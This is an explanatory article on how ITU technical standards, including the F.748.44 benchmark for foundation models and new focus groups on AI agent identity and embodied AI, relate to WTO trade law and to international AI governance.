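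This duty led the EU to change its rules on labelling tinned fish after a dispute with Peru. An EU regulation had allowed only one species, common in European waters, to be sold as "sardines". A voluntary standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN's food standards body, let other species use the word with a qualifier, as in "Pacific sardines". In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body found that the EU had failed to use the standard as a basis for its regulation. Peru, as the country that wanted the standard followed, had to prove that it would have met the EU's aims.

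Article 2.4 would have less effect on AI. It limits how governments regulate but does not require them to regulate. It covers goods, including a robot or a phone with a built-in model, but a chatbot used over the internet looks more like a service, and services fall under a separate WTO agreement with weaker wording on standards. Article 2.4 also excludes most of what governments buy for their own use.

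The origin of the standard matters too. In a 2012 dispute over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna, the WTO's Appellate Body held that an international standard must come from a body open to every member. The ITU would probably pass this test, but a private group of AI companies would not.

Enforcement is the weakest part. Only governments can bring a WTO case, so a developer or campaign group could not bring one against a country that ignored an ITU standard. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments. Unless the two sides have agreed on another procedure, the loser can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved.

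### F.748.44: a standard for testing AI models

Recommendation F.748.44 covers *foundation models*, large AI models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. Its backers call it the first international standard for *benchmarking* these models, which means giving them the same tests and comparing the scores. The recommendation, published as ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025), lists six qualities to test: understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness.

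The Recommendation also covers test data and scoring. According to ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment*, the data should include multiple-choice and subjective questions at different levels of difficulty. A program can mark the multiple-choice answers in seconds. People may have to judge the subjective answers, for example whether a summary of a medical report is clear, and careful judges can disagree.

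Reliability and robustness are the two qualities closest to safety. No section heading mentions dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, or the conditions for releasing a model. F.748.77, a companion standard approved in December 2025, adds security to the general assessment criteria. CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* describes the companion standard as a framework for performance, reliability and security.

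F.748.44 was approved quickly. It first appeared in Study Group 21's work programme in June 2024, the group consented to the draft on 24 January 2025, and it was approved 51 days later, on 16 March. It went through the fast track, so members evidently did not think it had policy or regulatory implications. The ITU record shows that the text did not change after it was circulated for Last Call, which could mean that members widely agreed with it or that few read it closely.

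It is hard to tell who uses the Recommendation. The ITU summary says it can help the industry analyse and improve models and help customers choose products, but names no company that has used it for either purpose. Stokel-Walker reported in July 2026 that supporters were turning it into a testing system, which they described as global public infrastructure. A working test service would make the standard easier to adopt, but would not oblige OpenAI or anyone else to submit a model.

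#### How it could become compulsory

Suppose Nigeria wanted OpenAI to meet F.748.44 before hospitals could use its models. Lawmakers or a regulator would have to:

1. name the edition of the standard and define which models and uses the rule covers
2. choose the test questions, including the languages, and decide what scores are good enough
3. appoint testers, or let OpenAI test its own models
4. set a date and a penalty

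The second step, deciding what level of accuracy is acceptable, is the hardest. A model might answer 92 per cent of medical questions correctly in English and 70 per cent in Hausa. The standard can help a regulator measure that gap, but Nigerian officials would still have to decide whether 70 per cent was acceptable for a hospital with no specialist.

Buyers could act sooner than lawmakers. The commission's member governments, and companies on it such as Pfizer and FedEx, are customers for AI. They could agree to ask suppliers for F.748.44 results in their next contracts. This would be worth doing only if the scores helped buyers predict how a model would perform in their own work.

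### The initiatives at the July 2026 summit

The AI for Good summit publicised three newer projects on AI standards. Two are *focus groups*, which do preparatory work for standards but cannot adopt them. The third comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-backed research institute.

| Project | Leadership | Planned work | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
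| Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI | Co-chairs Debora Comparin and Amir Banifatemi | Ways to identify AI agents, check their authority and withdraw trust | First meeting planned for Paris in November 2026 |
| Focus Group on Embodied AI for Multimedia Technologies | Chair from CAICT; vice-chairs from South Korea and India | Terms, technical gaps and tests for AI in robots and other physical systems | Third meeting planned for Hangzhou in October 2026 |
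| International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems | CAICT | Pooling organisations' tests and expertise | Launched in July 2026 |

Both focus groups began before the summit, although Stokel-Walker described them as new that week. A circular from ITU (2026) shows that Study Group 21 agreed on 19 February to create the embodied AI group and scheduled its first meeting for May. Study Group 17 settled the trust group's terms and first leaders in June, with Comparin, of the French company Thales, as chair and Liangliang Zhang of Huawei as vice-chair.

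The trust group plans to study how to record and revoke the permissions people give AI agents. If an agent tries to buy a train ticket, for example, the railway needs to know whose agent it is, whether that person has let it spend €100, and whether the permission still holds. The group will also consider when an agent should stop and ask a human. ITU (2026) announced the project as a way to keep agents accountable and under meaningful human control.

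Yet the group's terms of reference exclude "AI governance" and the protocols that agents use to communicate. The group can examine how a bank verifies an agent's authority to move money, but it would exceed its terms by recommending which decisions governments should forbid agents to make.

CAICT's initiative is looser. Tanner and colleagues report that it invites organisations around the world to share their testing resources. A related workshop on 8 July covered evaluation methods and international projects. Future Ethics, a company with a speaker at the workshop, called it an "open, exploratory discussion" in *UN AI for Good 2026* (2026). Any test that emerged would still have to go through a study group to become an ITU Recommendation.

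### Is governance really made in standards bodies?

Several people at the summit thought that standards mattered more than treaties. Bilel Jamoussi, deputy director of the ITU's standardisation bureau, called standards the most practical starting point for cooperation on AI governance. Anja Kaspersen of the IEEE argued that the most consequential decisions lie in technical architecture and standards. Stokel-Walker went further, writing that whoever writes the benchmarks decides what counts as safe, capable and trustworthy.

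The best evidence for this view comes from web security. Before a browser exchanges private data with a bank's website, it checks a digital certificate in a format based on ITU Recommendation X.509. No treaty requires the bank to use one, but without it customers' browsers would show a security warning. The trust group may study whether X.509 could work for AI agents. If it did, and the main platforms adopted it, shops and banks might refuse to deal with any developer's agents that lacked certificates.

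The ITU standardised the format of X.509 certificates, but Google, Apple, Mozilla and other browser makers decide which certificate issuers to trust. The same browser makers could make the equivalent decisions for agents. F.748.44 doesn't yet support Stokel-Walker's stronger claim, because a benchmark determines what counts as safe only once customers or regulators rely on its results.

#### Who writes the standards

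Chinese institutions have a large role in this work. CAICT leads the evaluation initiative, and its employee Yuntao Wang chairs the embodied AI group. A Yuntao Wang, probably the same person, was one of the four editors of F.748.44. Large companies are prominent too. Huawei, China Mobile and Thales belong to the coalition behind the trust group, along with the French and South Korean governments.

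The ITU responds that its members decide by consensus. In the ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* (2025), its standardisation director, Seizo Onoe, wrote that all participants' voices are heard in the process. A single substantive comment during a Last Call stops automatic approval, so a chair cannot push a text through alone. Arnaud Taddei, an executive at the American company Broadcom who chairs Study Group 17, partly blamed Western executives who no longer know what the ITU is. He told the summit that the Chinese "have planned it, they have organized themselves."

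Taddei's point explains the imbalance but does not remove it. Members who send engineers to every meeting write the drafts, and everyone else has a few weeks to find the problems. Civil society is also disadvantaged because the ITU restricted access to the draft of F.748.44 that went forward for consent. Both focus groups are open to outside experts, but neither can approve a standard. Still, a large Chinese role does not prove that a standard is biased. Critics would need to identify a test or requirement that favours Chinese models, and withdrawing from the work would make it harder to block one.

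The rivalry could also produce competing standards. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised thought the United States and China might split over standards for agents. A company selling in both countries might then have to build two identity systems, which an international standard is supposed to prevent.

#### What standards can measure

Engineers can standardise properties they know how to measure. One of the ITU's related standards uses *word error rate*, the number of mistakes in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. Another measures how quickly a model starts to answer. No similar measurement can establish whether police should use facial recognition at a protest, because people who agree on its accuracy may still disagree about the right to protest anonymously.

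Supporters can reply that technical choices already have political effects. If a benchmark contains only English and Chinese questions, a model can get an excellent score and still give dangerous medical advice in Tigrinya. A government that wants its languages tested therefore has good reason to attend the study group, even if the meeting looks purely technical. Standards can also cover procedures, for instance by requiring a record of who approved an agent's payment.

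The ITU can send openly political texts through its traditional process, which gives governments more control but also makes agreement harder. A standard on when police should use facial recognition, for example, could pass only if governments that already disagree about the issue did not object. Study groups are therefore likely to make most progress on the questions governments disagree about least.

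#### The speed of adoption

Writing a standard can take longer than the fast-track figures suggest. The trust group was due to first meet four months after its announcement, and its reports will only feed into a later standard. Constantin (2026) noted in *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* that many organisations already could not say how many agents they were running or what each could do.

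Companies can create technical standards without waiting for the ITU. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a way to connect AI models to outside tools and data, in November 2024, and other developers soon adopted it. The ITU's experts sometimes respond to software that is already in use. In June 2026, for example, Study Group 17 took up a report on security threats in OpenClaw, an open-source system for running agents.

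A later standard can still be useful if it makes competing products work together or gives regulators a common test. A test's method can also stay in use after its questions are replaced. For example, a study group might keep the same rules for scoring medical advice while testers replace questions that have appeared in models' training data. Onoe accepts that speed is a problem, writing in *AI for Good 2026* that standards need to keep pace with agents.

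ITU reported that Study Group 21 had published more than 150 Recommendations related to AI by November 2025. The number of buyers and regulators who require the tests in these Recommendations would be a better measure of how much they govern than the number published.
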